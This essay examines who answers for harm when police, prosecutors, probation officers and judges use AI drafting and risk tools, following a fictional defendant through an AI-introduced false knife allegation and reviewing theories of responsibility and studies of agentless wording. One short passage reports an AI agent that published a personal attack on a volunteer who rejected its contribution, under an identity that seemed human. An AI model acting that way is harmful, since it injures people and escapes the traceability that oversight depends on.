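# AI and Untraceable Harm in Official Decisions: Who Answers When Courts and Agencies Use AI

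## Who answers for an official decision, and where AI enters it

In an official decision, somebody uses public authority over another person, for example to arrest them, charge them, stop their benefits or send them to prison. Most of these decisions carry an official's name, because a police officer signs the report, a prosecutor signs the charge and a judge signs the order. A person harmed by a mistake therefore knows, in principle, where to go for an explanation.

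Police forces, courts and public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper by McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) for the inspectorate of probation services in England and Wales, reports examples at almost every stage of the criminal process. Some of the tools are large language models, which produce text, as ChatGPT does. Others make statistical predictions from past cases. The worry is that when software supplies some of the words or numbers behind a harmful decision, nobody can trace the harm to a person who must answer for it. Whether this is right depends partly on what "answer for" means.

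### What it means to answer for a decision

"Accountability" often means little more than good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower sense. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) credits this narrower sense with particular influence on later work about algorithms. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an agency, must explain and justify some conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, so a judge whose ruling survives an appeal has still answered for it. An agency that posts its procedures on a website is transparent,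 but it has not been held to account until a forum questions it.

To hold anyone to account, a forum needs to know who did what. The political scientist Johan Olsen, in a passage that appears in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, puts "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" ahead of applying standards and imposing sanctions. Traceability is the ability to establish afterwards who or what contributed each part of a decision or document. It depends on records such as saved drafts and an audit trail, which is a stored log of who did what to a file and when. Keeping these records takes money and time. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe how Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, tried language models for writing witness statements. The officers taking statements had less paperwork, but the force's disclosure officer and the prosecutors had more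 because they had to disclose every version of each statement.

It is harder to establish who should answer for a decision when a group makes it. Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands": so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what, and how far each person should answer for it. A related effect is diffusion of responsibility, in which each of several contributors feels, or is held by others, less answerable because responsibility is shared. Psychologists first used the term for bystanders who each assume that somebody else will call for help. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, an opinion column in Slaw, describes asking managers and lawyers who was responsible for AI in their organisations. They kept replying that there was a committee, that the IT department had said it was fine, or that they trusted their people. Each reply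 is reasonable, but an organisation can give all of them without anyone being responsible for the risk.

So three questions need separate answers:

- Can anyone find the author of the harmful step?
- Does anyone feel responsible for it?
- Does anyone have to answer for it?

Traceability and accountability can easily exist without each other. A log may identify the officer who let a false sentence through, yet no forum may ever ask that officer about it. A court may also order an agency to pay compensation without learning which employee made the mistake. Bovens calls holding the organisation answerable in this way corporate accountability, and lists it among several responses to the problem of many hands. The others are to hold the person at the top answerable for everyone, any member answerable for the whole, or each individual answerable for their own contribution. The last approach, which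 he thinks is morally the most adequate, also needs traceability the most.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between being a cause of a harm, holding a role with duties attached, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, a broad test that an AI system can pass. An AI system cannot be liable, because it is not a legal person, and Porter and colleagues adopt the standard view that it cannot be morally responsible either. Software may therefore be among the causes of a bad decision, but a human being or an institution has to answer for it. Being a cause does not by itself make someone blameworthy, and the person nearest the harm may be a scapegoat. Theorists disagree about whether there are cases where nobody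 meets the conditions for responsibility (a responsibility gap) or whether institutions merely use the machine to distance themselves from their own decisions (agency laundering).

### One defendant, from arrest to sentence

AI can play three roles in a case like the one that follows. It can write the record, turning events or speech into the text that others will treat as the account of what happened. It can recommend a decision or produce a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. And it can draft the order that a judge will sign, including the reasons for the decision.

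Ray Dolan and his American county are fictional. The county uses an AI tool at every step, and the tools resemble real or planned ones from several places. One evening Dolan and a friend argue with a security guard outside a pharmacy over some stolen razors. The friend pulls a knife and runs off. Dolan shoves the guard, and a police officer arrests Dolan. "His buddy pulled a knife on me," the guard says, and the officer's body camera records it.

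**The police report.** Before AI, the officer wrote the report from memory, notes and perhaps the footage. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes several newer arrangements. With some products, the officer types in facts or answers spoken questions. In the most ambitious arrangement, the software transcribes the body-camera audio and produces a first draft (the text before any person edits it) without the officer's direct involvement. The officer then reviews and edits the draft and gives a sign-off, a formal statement of having reviewed the document and adopted it as one's own. In Dolan's case, the first draft has Dolan pulling the knife. The officer, at the end of a long shift, corrects a street name, misses the error about the knife and signs.

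**The charge.** Prosecutors don't witness the events themselves, so they have always had to rely on what the police send them. AI may now reduce how much of it they read. In England and Wales, the Leveson Review, an official review of the criminal courts, has recommended that police and prosecutors use AI summarisation tools to prepare case files, as McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note. Dolan's prosecutor reads a one-paragraph summary that mentions a knife and charges him with assault with a deadly weapon as well as theft.

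**The risk score.** *On Probation* (Song, 2026) dates risk estimation by correctional staff to the early 1900s, when probation officers weighed factors such as a person's criminal record, age, marital status and income. Statistical formulas now do much of that weighing, and many involve no AI in the current sense. The Offender Assessment System, which probation officers in England and Wales have used since the early 2000s, adds up weighted factors, and McClory-Tiarks and colleagues class it as an actuarial tool, not an AI one. Newer tools may learn patterns from past cases. Dolan's county uses one of these, whose inputs include whether the current charge involves a weapon. His score goes from low to medium, and a judge sets bail that he cannot pay.

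Dolan, still in jail, takes a deal in which he pleads guilty to theft and simple assault and the prosecutor drops the weapon charge. His lawyer, who has many other clients, never plays the recording. Plea bargains settle more than 95 per cent of cases in the United States. In an essay that FlaglerLive reposted in 2026, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson warns that, because of this, there may never be a chance to check whether an AI-drafted report captured the scene.

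Before sentencing, a probation officer usually investigates the defendant and writes a presentence report for the judge. AI may now help at several points. *Supervisors approve AI service to address staffing shortage at probation department* (Turlock Journal) describes a system in Stanislaus County, California, whose tasks include summarising police reports and drafting case notes. A British pilot listed in the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* turns recorded interviews into draft notes, one of several inputs to the final report. Placer County, also in California, plans to generate reports automatically, with officers keeping final authority over the contents, according to *Inside Placer County's Decision to Shape AI-Driven Probation* (McMaken, 2026), an article on the website of the county's software supplier. Some use is unofficial. *Corrections labels staff's AI use as 'unacceptable'*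 (Sherwood) reports that New Zealand's corrections department warned staff after some used AI to draft formal reports.

A judge decides the sentence and may depart from the probation officer's recommendation. Judges have long had human staff to help with research and drafting. Los Angeles and Riverside counties are now testing Learned Hand, a tool that drafts orders and research memos. Judges use it mainly in civil cases so far, but documents CalMatters obtained for *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) raise the possibility of criminal use. Judges in the Los Angeles pilot must review and edit each draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, and the court's spokesman likened the tool to the help judges already get from staff, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The tool can also work from samples of a judge's writing,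 which presumably makes it harder for readers to tell which sentences the judge wrote. Judges in England and Wales have access to Microsoft's general-purpose assistant Copilot, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026).

Dolan's judge receives a draft order that cites "the defendant's use of a knife" as a reason for jail instead of probation. The judge changes two sentences, leaves the one about the knife as it is, and signs the order.

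### Why the knife keeps coming back

The prosecutor had dropped the weapon charge. How did the knife reach the judge?

For *Supervising Sentencing* (2024), O'Leary collected almost 200 internal policy documents from the American agencies whose officers write presentence reports, which are often the judge's main source of information about the defendant and the crime. The report templates typically call for an "official version" of the offence beside the defendant's version. For the official version, agencies ask the officer to summarise the police reports and charging papers, not to speak to witnesses or look at surveillance footage. They want the summary to include everything the police alleged, whatever the defendant was finally convicted of. The judge may therefore read an allegation even when the charge based on it did not lead to a conviction.

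Dolan gets to give his side, and he truthfully tells the probation officer that he never had a knife. But agencies also instruct officers to note differences between the defendant's version and the official one, and to assess his attitude to the crime, including whether he shows remorse. Because the official version includes a knife, Dolan's denial can look like a refusal to accept what he did, so correcting the error can count against him.

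Each later reader in this chain relies on a document, having not seen the event. By sentencing day, the police report, the charging summary and the presentence report all mention a knife. A busy judge could take them for three sources in agreement, when all three repeat one mistaken line from a first draft. AI tools that summarise earlier documents lengthen the chain without adding new evidence, and even a perfectly faithful summary of a wrong report repeats its errors.

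After sentencing, the presentence report continues to influence how a prison classifies the defendant, whether a parole board releases him, and sometimes how another judge sentences him years later. Song adds that family courts consider these reports when they decide custody and visits, and she borrows the phrase "life histories" to describe them. The mention of a knife now in Dolan's report could therefore affect later decisions about him.

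### What was already hard to trace

Everything in this story could happen without AI. A tired officer can mishear a guard, and the same false line would then pass through the same steps. Human staff drafted orders for judges to sign long before Learned Hand. Bovens was writing about committees and civil servants when he called the conduct of organisations a product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Older computer systems raised the problem too. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* takes up, identified four barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers: many hands; "bugs", which people treat as inevitable rather than as somebody's fault; the habit of blaming the computer; and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

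Courts and agencies already made it hard to trace a decision to a person, and AI may make it harder by changing what the officer does. An officer who writes "Dolan pulled a knife" has composed a false sentence, and a lawyer can ask what the officer heard. If the officer instead signs an AI draft containing that sentence, the officer has only failed to delete it, which may seem less serious both to the officer and to anyone judging the officer. No court can put the program that produced the sentence under oath or punish it. AI also increases the number of people involved. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues point to developers, data providers, policymakers and frontline users, and ask whether the practitioner who followed a system, the organisation that deployed it or the developer who designed it should answer for the harm.

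AI could also make authors easier to find. An officer's memory leaves nothing to compare with the finished report, but a tool that works from a recording starts from something others can replay, and software can store every draft and edit at little cost. If Dolan's county had kept the first draft with the signed report, a clerk could find out in ten minutes where the mention of the knife came from. Everyone involved might still feel less responsible, though, and being able to find the author would not by itself oblige anybody to explain the sentence to Dolan.

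## Theories of responsibility in decisions shared by people and machines

Suppose a clerk does trace the mistaken mention of a knife in Ray Dolan's file to an AI-written first draft. The clerk still doesn't know who is responsible for the error, because the officer signed the draft, the prosecutor and the judge relied on it, the county bought the tool, and a company built it.

### Many hands and familiar excuses

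The political theorist Dennis Thompson was the first to analyse the problem of many hands under that name. Thompson (1980) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, distorts what responsibility means. He wanted to know what each official had done. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds a person responsible only if their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

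These tests excuse fewer officials than they might seem to. An official may say that someone else would have done the same thing. In an organisation this is often true, but if it excuses one official, it excuses each of the others, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it, setting aside any other act that would have been enough to cause the harm. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A manager can be responsible without having been able to foresee the exact mistake, as long as she should have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable. Not having heard of Dolan therefore doesn't excuse a police chief who knows that a drafting tool sometimes confuses two speakers.

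Responsibility also depends on how the outcome is described. No one in the county caused Dolan's jail sentence alone, but one officer signed a report that contained a false statement.

Even so, Thompson thinks that some harms exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults, and for these he turns to the design of the organisation. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals. Its report stated that "information was not shared", which left reformers unsure whose job to redesign. He would have investigators establish who did what, and then appoint named overseers to answer for the structure in future. This adds more people, as he admits, but with more precisely defined duties. He also recognises that overseers need independence as well as inside knowledge, but tend to get that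 knowledge by being close to the people they oversee. I expect this problem to be worse with AI tools, because the supplier holds much of the knowledge.

### The responsibility gap and its denial

Thompson holds that individuals can nearly always be assigned some share of responsibility. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the computer scientist Andreas Matthias argued that when machines learn, there can be cases where no one deserves a share. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. If a machine changes its own rules during use, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour, so neither has the control that responsibility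 requires.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, and somebody loses a lot of money. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, which built the lift competently and could not have foreseen this. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

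A person signs a police report, which seems to close the responsibility gap. Matthias discusses human checking in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he writes, nobody would need the machine. That answer is weaker for Dolan's officer, who was at the pharmacy and has the recording but lacks time. Matthias also mentions cases where supervision is impossible for economic reasons, and an agency that buys a drafting tool to save hours won't want officers to spend those hours replaying footage. But somebody in the agency decides how much checking to pay for, and so has control over it. The officer may therefore have a partial excuse without there being a responsibility gap.

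The article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap more generally, as a mismatch between how much responsibility people can bear according to leading theories and how much there should be according to strong intuitions. One can therefore deny that a gap exists either by finding more responsibility or by arguing that the intuitions call for too much.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard mainly does the former. He treats holding someone responsible as a flexible practice with several parts, such as judging a person's character, asking for reasons and imposing sanctions. An unpredictable machine may rule out one of these but leave the others available. Tigard also thinks the practice can extend to technological entities themselves. His first point seems right to me for officials, since a county that could not have predicted a particular false sentence can still explain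 why it bought the tool and how it tested it. His second point helps Dolan less, because engineers can correct or withdraw a program but he would still have nobody to question.

The law can leave a responsibility gap even if morality does not. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, describe a Hong Kong investor who sued for $23 million over losses made by a trading computer. They argue that if all the humans involved met their duties of care, current law offers no compensation when only the machine failed. They find a different gap where people and software work so closely together that nobody can tell which of them erred. Their example is a team of journalists who use algorithms to search leaked documents and then accuse the wrong person. Dolan's county would be in the same position if it had not kept the first draft. Beckers and Teubner propose enterprise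 liability for such joint work, so that a victim would not have to prove whether the human or the machine made the mistake.

### Agency laundering

A claim that nobody could have controlled the machine may also be convenient for the person making it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this with mixing illegal cash into the takings of a legitimate business. On their account, a person or organisation launders its agency when five conditions hold:

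1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It gives another person, process or machine a causal part in those decisions.
3. It implies that this contribution has some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the result itself.
5. It therefore fails to account properly for things it is responsible for.

People can conceal their responsibility for a decision without using a computer. In the main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid a quarrel, the head appoints a committee of people who already oppose the subject, then tells the subject's defenders that the committee decided. By contrast, a head who expects the same vote but delegates out of a sincere belief in departmental democracy has only the delegation to explain, and isn't concealing it.

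Rubel and colleagues think that Houston's school district laundered its agency. The district used EVAAS, a statistical system that scores teachers from their pupils' test results, to help decide whom to dismiss. It defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But pupils' progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find that contribution marginal. Teachers also had no practical way to have a score checked, because recalculating one score meant recalculating all of them. The district told teachers that it was dismissing them because they were ineffective, but the scores could not establish that they were.

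Rubel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about *Loomis*, a Wisconsin case in which a judge at sentencing mentioned the defendant's risk scores from a program called COMPAS. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had also given independent reasons for it, but forbade judges to use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this keeps responsibility with the trial judge, so there is no laundering.

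I find this too generous. They concede that the judge may have invented independent reasons for a conclusion the score had suggested. Any judge can write that other factors supported the result, and a reader of the opinion cannot check. The five conditions are better at exposing an agency that gives a bad explanation than a judge who gives a plausible but false one. The conditions also don't settle whether someone can launder agency without intending to, which matters for an officer who sincerely believes the software was right.

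Rubel and colleagues take no side on responsibility gaps, but they warn that claiming one exists can be a form of agency laundering. They imagine a toymaker whose learning robot injures a child. If the company replies that machine learning is opaque and nobody could have anticipated the injury, it draws attention away from its decision to sell a robot it had not fully tested. An organisation can also draw attention away from its own decisions by placing a person in an automated process to take the blame, as a "moral crumple zone".

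### Whether an algorithm is easier to inspect than a person

People are opaque too, as Matthias himself notes in a footnote. We cannot look into each other's heads, so we rely on examinations, tests and watching what people do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can be easier to investigate than people. An official accused of discrimination may lie about the reasons for a decision or may not know them. An algorithm's builders, by contrast, must choose what it predicts, which inputs it uses and which past cases it learns from. An investigator can examine all of these choices, and can also change one input and run the program again. Kleinberg and colleagues make this conditional on regulation, since somebody has to keep the data and allow access to them.

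Dolan's risk score illustrates their argument well. If an expert removes the knife from the data and the score drops from medium to low, the knife made the difference. Nobody can rerun a judge's decision this way. But the test would not show how the knife got into the data. It is also less informative for a text generator, which may produce different wording each time, especially if the supplier has since replaced the model. And the argument covers only the algorithm's part in the decision. A judge who weighs the score against everything else in the file still exercises the human discretion that Kleinberg and colleagues find so hard to inspect.

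### A theorem about shared decisions

Could one arrange the steps of a decision so that responsibility never falls on more than one participant? Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, answer this mathematically. They represent a decision procedure as a tree. At each branching point one agent chooses the next branch, and each end point has an outcome, such as detention or release. The agents move one after another and know all earlier moves. Four definitions do most of the work:

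- **Counterfactual responsibility:** an agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path taken, the agent had a strategy to prevent it whatever the others did.
- **Diffusion:** at least two agents are responsible at the same end point. (This is narrower than the psychological sense of the term, since neither of them need feel or seem any less answerable.)
- **Dictator:** an agent who can guarantee any of the possible outcomes from the start, whatever the others do.
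- **Elected dictatorship:** a procedure in which, on every path, there is some point at which one agent can guarantee any of the possible outcomes.

We can find out what an agent can guarantee by working backwards from the end points. Let *S* be the set of outcomes the agent wants. Every end point with an outcome in *S* is winning. A point where the agent moves is winning if at least one next point is winning, while a point where somebody else moves is winning only if all next points are. The agent is responsible for an outcome *Y* if the path to *Y* includes a point that is winning when *S* contains every outcome except *Y*.

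When an adviser recommends detention or release and a judge can then choose either one regardless of the recommendation, the judge is a dictator in the technical sense. The adviser can't guarantee either outcome, so the judge alone is responsible for whichever one occurs.

Now suppose that a judge can detain someone only if an officer files a request. If the officer files one, the judge either confirms the detention or refuses it. The table gives the results for both procedures.

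| What happens | Could the adviser or officer have prevented it for certain? | Could the judge have prevented it for certain? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommends, judge detains or releases | No | Yes, by deciding the other way | Judge |
| Officer files, judge confirms detention | Yes, by not filing | Yes, by refusing | Both: diffusion |
| Officer files, judge refuses, person goes free | No | Yes, by confirming | Judge |
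| Officer does not file, person goes free | No, the judge might have refused | No, the case never arrived | Nobody: a gap |

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if it is a dictatorship, in the case of two agents, or an elected dictatorship, in the case of more than two.

The filing procedure illustrates the main idea of the proof. The officer could have ended the matter with a release but passed it to the judge, who chose detention when another choice was available. Both could have prevented the detention, so both are responsible. Responsibility is shared in the same way whenever one agent could have closed a case with one outcome and another agent later chooses a different one. Naumov and Tao reduce every diffusion-free procedure to its smallest equivalent tree and show that whoever chooses last in that tree must have every outcome available.

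The result for two agents then follows from game theory. On every path, one agent becomes able to dictate the outcome, so we can treat the procedure as a race to gain that power first. In a finite two-player race with no draws, one player can always force a win. That player could therefore have secured any outcome from the beginning.

A third agent makes other arrangements possible. If a clerk assigns each file to one of two judges, who then decides alone, nobody is a dictator at the start, because the clerk can't determine the outcome and neither judge can be sure of getting the file. But whichever judge gets it is solely responsible for the decision.

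The theorem does not work in reverse, because responsibility can be diffuse even when there is a dictator. Under the US Constitution, Congress counts as a dictator because it can pass a bill over the President's veto or reject it at the outset. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, either could have made it law, so both are responsible for its failure.

Four endings are easy to check by hand. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) prove that when a procedure has many participants and is written compactly as logical formulas, checking it for diffusion is computationally hard in general, and checking it for gaps belongs to an even harder class.

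### How far the model fits a court

Under this definition, an agent is responsible only if they could have *guaranteed* a different outcome. This clears advisers of all responsibility, even those who gave careless advice. In *The Responsibility of Advisers*, Thompson (2004) rejects three similar arguments for absolving advisers, based on causation, intention and role, because each treats one feature of advising as the only test of responsibility.

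The officer who doesn't file also escapes responsibility. Jiang and Naumov discuss a real procedure with the same structure. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Suppose the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and DNA evidence later proves the prisoner innocent. The board could not have guaranteed survival, because the governor might have refused too, and the governor could not overrule the board, so neither is counterfactually responsible. But Jiang and Naumov note that logicians have another concept, under which agents are responsible for what their own actions make certain. Under that concept the board is responsible, because its refusal made the execution certain. Thompson's treatment of "someone else would have done it" leads to the same conclusion. I think most people would agree, so this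 gap seems to come from the definition of counterfactual responsibility and not from the procedure.

Diffusion of responsibility can sometimes protect people. Jiang and Naumov call it undesirable because each party may blame the other, but a person facing detention is safer when either of two officials can stop it. A county that reduced its officers to advisers would have a simpler decision tree but one fewer safeguard.

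The theorem also assumes that every agent knows all earlier moves. Jiang and Naumov use an example to show how much can depend on this assumption. A dance team of one woman and two men must send a woman and a man to a ceremony in matching colours. If all three choose their costumes separately and the woman matches neither man, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If the woman chooses last and knows what the men have picked, she can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

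A judge who sees only a finished police report lacks this kind of knowledge. In the report, Dolan looks the same as a man who really did pull a knife. The judge could be certain of not jailing him over a false report of a knife only by ignoring every report of one. That still counts as a strategy in the model, but no sensible judge could follow it. Thompson's test of ignorance works better here, because applying it means asking whether the judge should have requested the recording and whether the county should have saved the first draft.

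Naumov and Tao write of the accountability of "humans and machines" and allow either to be an agent in the tree. Suppose the clerk may send a file to either a judge or a program, and the recipient decides alone. This is an elected dictatorship, so no ending has diffusion or a gap, but in half of the endings the only responsible party is software. Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, the responsibility should probably pass to the system's owners and manufacturers. That is sensible, but it can bring diffusion back, since a system may have several.

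### When no one can occupy the answering role

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that most research treats failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove. They focus on arrangements where nobody available can explain the conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences, a condition they call "constitutive AI unaccountability". They claim that while such an arrangement lasts, no amount of effort within it will produce accountability.

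Fifteen papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals yielded nine categories of such conditions, divided into 20 themes. Several go beyond what a decision tree can represent. One is nominal responsibility, where the formally responsible person lacks the authority to intervene. Another is erosion over time, as developers leave and models change. A third, which came up only in the interviews, is that some people who build or operate AI systems don't know that accountability standards exist.

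Nguyen and colleagues tried their 20 questions on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and detected 17 of the conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. This was primarily a failure of traceability, since the agent used an identity that seemed human and nobody could identify the person operating it for more than a week.

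The claim about effort is weaker than it first sounds. Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a continuum and say that most could be resolved, some with existing measures and others by changing rules, liability or incentives. Accountability is conceptually impossible only at the far end, as when people expect software to be punished or show remorse, and the remedy there is to assign liability to humans or restrict the system's use. They also caution that their findings may not apply to criminal justice. A court has an advantage over OpenClaw's critics because a judge's name is on the order, but nominal responsibility could still arise there. If Dolan's officer must sign 30 drafts in a shift and cannot refuse the tool, the signature identifies someone who had little chance to prevent the error.

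## How wording can hide who acted: studies of language and of AI text

A signature shows who adopted a document but not who did the things it describes, and English grammar makes that information easy to leave out.

### How a sentence loses its actor

Anyone who writes "Officer Reyes searched the car" has to name somebody, because the verb needs a subject. An agentless sentence reports an act without naming who did it. Writers can produce one in several ways:

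- They can use an agentless passive: "The car was searched." Grammar allows "by Officer Reyes" at the end but doesn't require it.
- They can turn the act into a noun, which linguists call nominalisation: "A search took place."
- They can choose a euphemism, a milder expression for something unpleasant: "The vehicle received additional attention."
- They can give a vague cause: "An incident resulted in damage to the vehicle."

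An official statement can combine several wordings that leave out who acted. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) quotes a tweet that the Los Angeles police press office sent in 2021, after police killed Daniel Elena Lopez and 14-year-old Valentina Orellana-Peralta. According to the tweet, "an OIS occurred" (an officer-involved shooting), a round "penetrated a wall", and officers found a girl "who was struck by gunfire". The tweet says that officers approached a suspect and searched a dressing room, but not that they shot anyone.

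A sentence can leave out who acted without being evasive. If nobody knows who robbed a shop, it is honest to write "the shop was robbed." The omission matters more when the writer knows who acted and the reader needs to know.

Ray Dolan's case shows how much a reader can lose. Let the judge be Judge Marsh and the officer be Officer Reyes.

| Sentence in the file | What a reader can no longer ask |
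|---|---|
| "Judge Marsh jailed Ray Dolan because Officer Reyes reported that he had pulled a knife." | Nothing so far. A lawyer can ask Marsh why she relied on the report and Reyes what the guard said. |
| "Ray Dolan was jailed because he was reported to have pulled a knife." | Why Marsh relied on the report, or what Reyes heard, because the sentence has neither name. |
| "Incarceration followed a report of weapon use." | Whether anyone made a decision at all, or what the weapon was. |
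| "Owing to identified risk factors, a custodial placement was appropriate." | Whether the knife story is true, because there is no knife in the sentence. |

The last version is the worst for Dolan because he can't deny an allegation he can't see. The judge's name is still on the order, where a reader can find it, but Reyes's name may be only in the original police report, which a parole board reading a summary years later might not have.

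Nouns can also make it look as though somebody has already taken responsibility. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of academic writing about generative AI in universities, gives the example "Verification is essential", which leaves open who must check the claims. A rough automated count in the same study found 800 passives, 780 of which did not name who acted. A county policy of "verification of AI drafts" also leaves open who must do the checking until the county tells a particular person to replay the recording.

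### Bandura on euphemism and displaced responsibility

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura considered how such wording affects the people who use it. He argued that people normally refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they can do harm without much guilt if they find a way to switch off that self-condemnation. He called this moral disengagement.

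Euphemism makes a harmful act easier to carry out by giving it a respectable name. Bandura cited an experiment in which adults behaved more aggressively when an assault had a sanitised label. He also discussed the agentless passive, which makes an act look like the work of nameless forces. In displacement of responsibility, which he listed separately from diffusion of responsibility, people see their conduct as something an authority told them to do.

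A benefits clerk who "actions a cessation" because "the system requires it" both uses a euphemism and displaces responsibility. Bandura had human superiors in mind, so applying his theory to software extends it. The theory also concerns how the clerk feels, and someone reading the file might still blame the clerk.

### Experiments on wording and blame

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about a Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In one version "she toppled the candle", while in the other "the candle toppled". The wording of the rest of the accident differed in the same way. Both versions mention Mrs Smith and use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

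Students who read that she toppled the candle blamed her more than other students did (4.83 compared with 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 in damage, an average of $935 compared with $689.

To test whether students charged her more only because they blamed her more, Fausey and Boroditsky told another 179 students that an independent panel had already rated her blame as low, middling or high. The wording still made a difference. Payments averaged $731 when it said she acted and $578 when it didn't. The panel's rating had a much larger effect, raising average payments from $426 when it was low to $974 when it was high.

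The third experiment used the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast, an event most participants already knew about. Some of the 589 participants only read an account, and others also watched the video before or after reading. Those who read that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" gave him 39 per cent of the blame. Those who read that a snap unfastened and the bodice tore gave him 30 per cent, and gave more to chance. Seeing the video did not remove the effect, which suggests that a recording won't necessarily cancel the influence of the wording in a police report that accompanies it.

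*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect* (Tonković et al., 2022) repeated the two restaurant experiments in English and Croatian. The effect appeared again in English, but the Croatian results were mixed, according to *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

It is less clear that these readers were mistaken. "The candle toppled" suggests an accident more strongly than "she toppled the candle" does, and speakers seem to choose their verbs accordingly. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched someone cause damage and then described it. Those who thought the damage was intentional were more likely to make the person the subject of the verb. So it is fairly sensible for a reader to treat the verb as a clue to what the writer believed. That clue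 could mislead if the verb came from a language model's stylistic habits, because the model did not see the event and the officer may not have thought about the verb.

Fausey and Boroditsky studied records of trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. They found guilty verdicts in 76 per cent of cases whose records contained "broke it" and 70 per cent of those with "it broke". This doesn't show that the wording influenced the verdicts because, as they point out, witnesses may have used "broke it" when the defendant was more clearly guilty.

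Moreno-Medina and colleagues tested the passive voice, which Fausey and Boroditsky had not, in a study of how American television reports police killings. They analysed about 467,000 sentences broadcast from 2013 to 2019, using software to detect passives, nominalisations, missing agents and verbs such as "die" that need no agent. They compared stories about police killings with stories about gun killings by civilians, keeping only those civilian stories that named the suspect, so that the journalists could have said who did it. At least one of the four forms appeared in 35.6 per cent of stories about police killings and 28.8 per cent of those about civilian killings. The gap was wider in opening sentences.

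They then showed 2,402 people a short news story with one of four headlines:

- "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man"
- "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer"
- "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting"
- "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting"

The passive headline that still named a police officer made no significant difference. The two "officer-involved" headlines, which left out who fired, together reduced the share of participants who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13 per cent, and reduced support for legal penalties by 8 per cent. Half the participants also read that the victim "was reportedly armed", which lowered the share who held the officer morally responsible by the same 9 points.

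The problem seems to be the loss of the actor, so advice to avoid the passive is slightly misdirected. A passive sentence that ends with "by Officer Reyes" still names who acted.

When researchers asked participants to retell the story, some also left out who had killed the man. Of those who had read the active headline, 92 per cent said that police had killed or shot him. The figure was 16 percentage points lower for the "died" headline but about the same for "was killed in an officer-involved shooting". Readers of that last headline mostly understood what had happened but still judged the officer less harshly.

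Participants also tended to copy the grammar they had read, which suggests that when one document leaves out the actor, the next might too. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found signs of this outside the laboratory, in official statements about shootings from six police departments. Statements with more wording that hid who acted tended to go with news coverage that had more of it. Station ownership and political slant did not explain the pattern.

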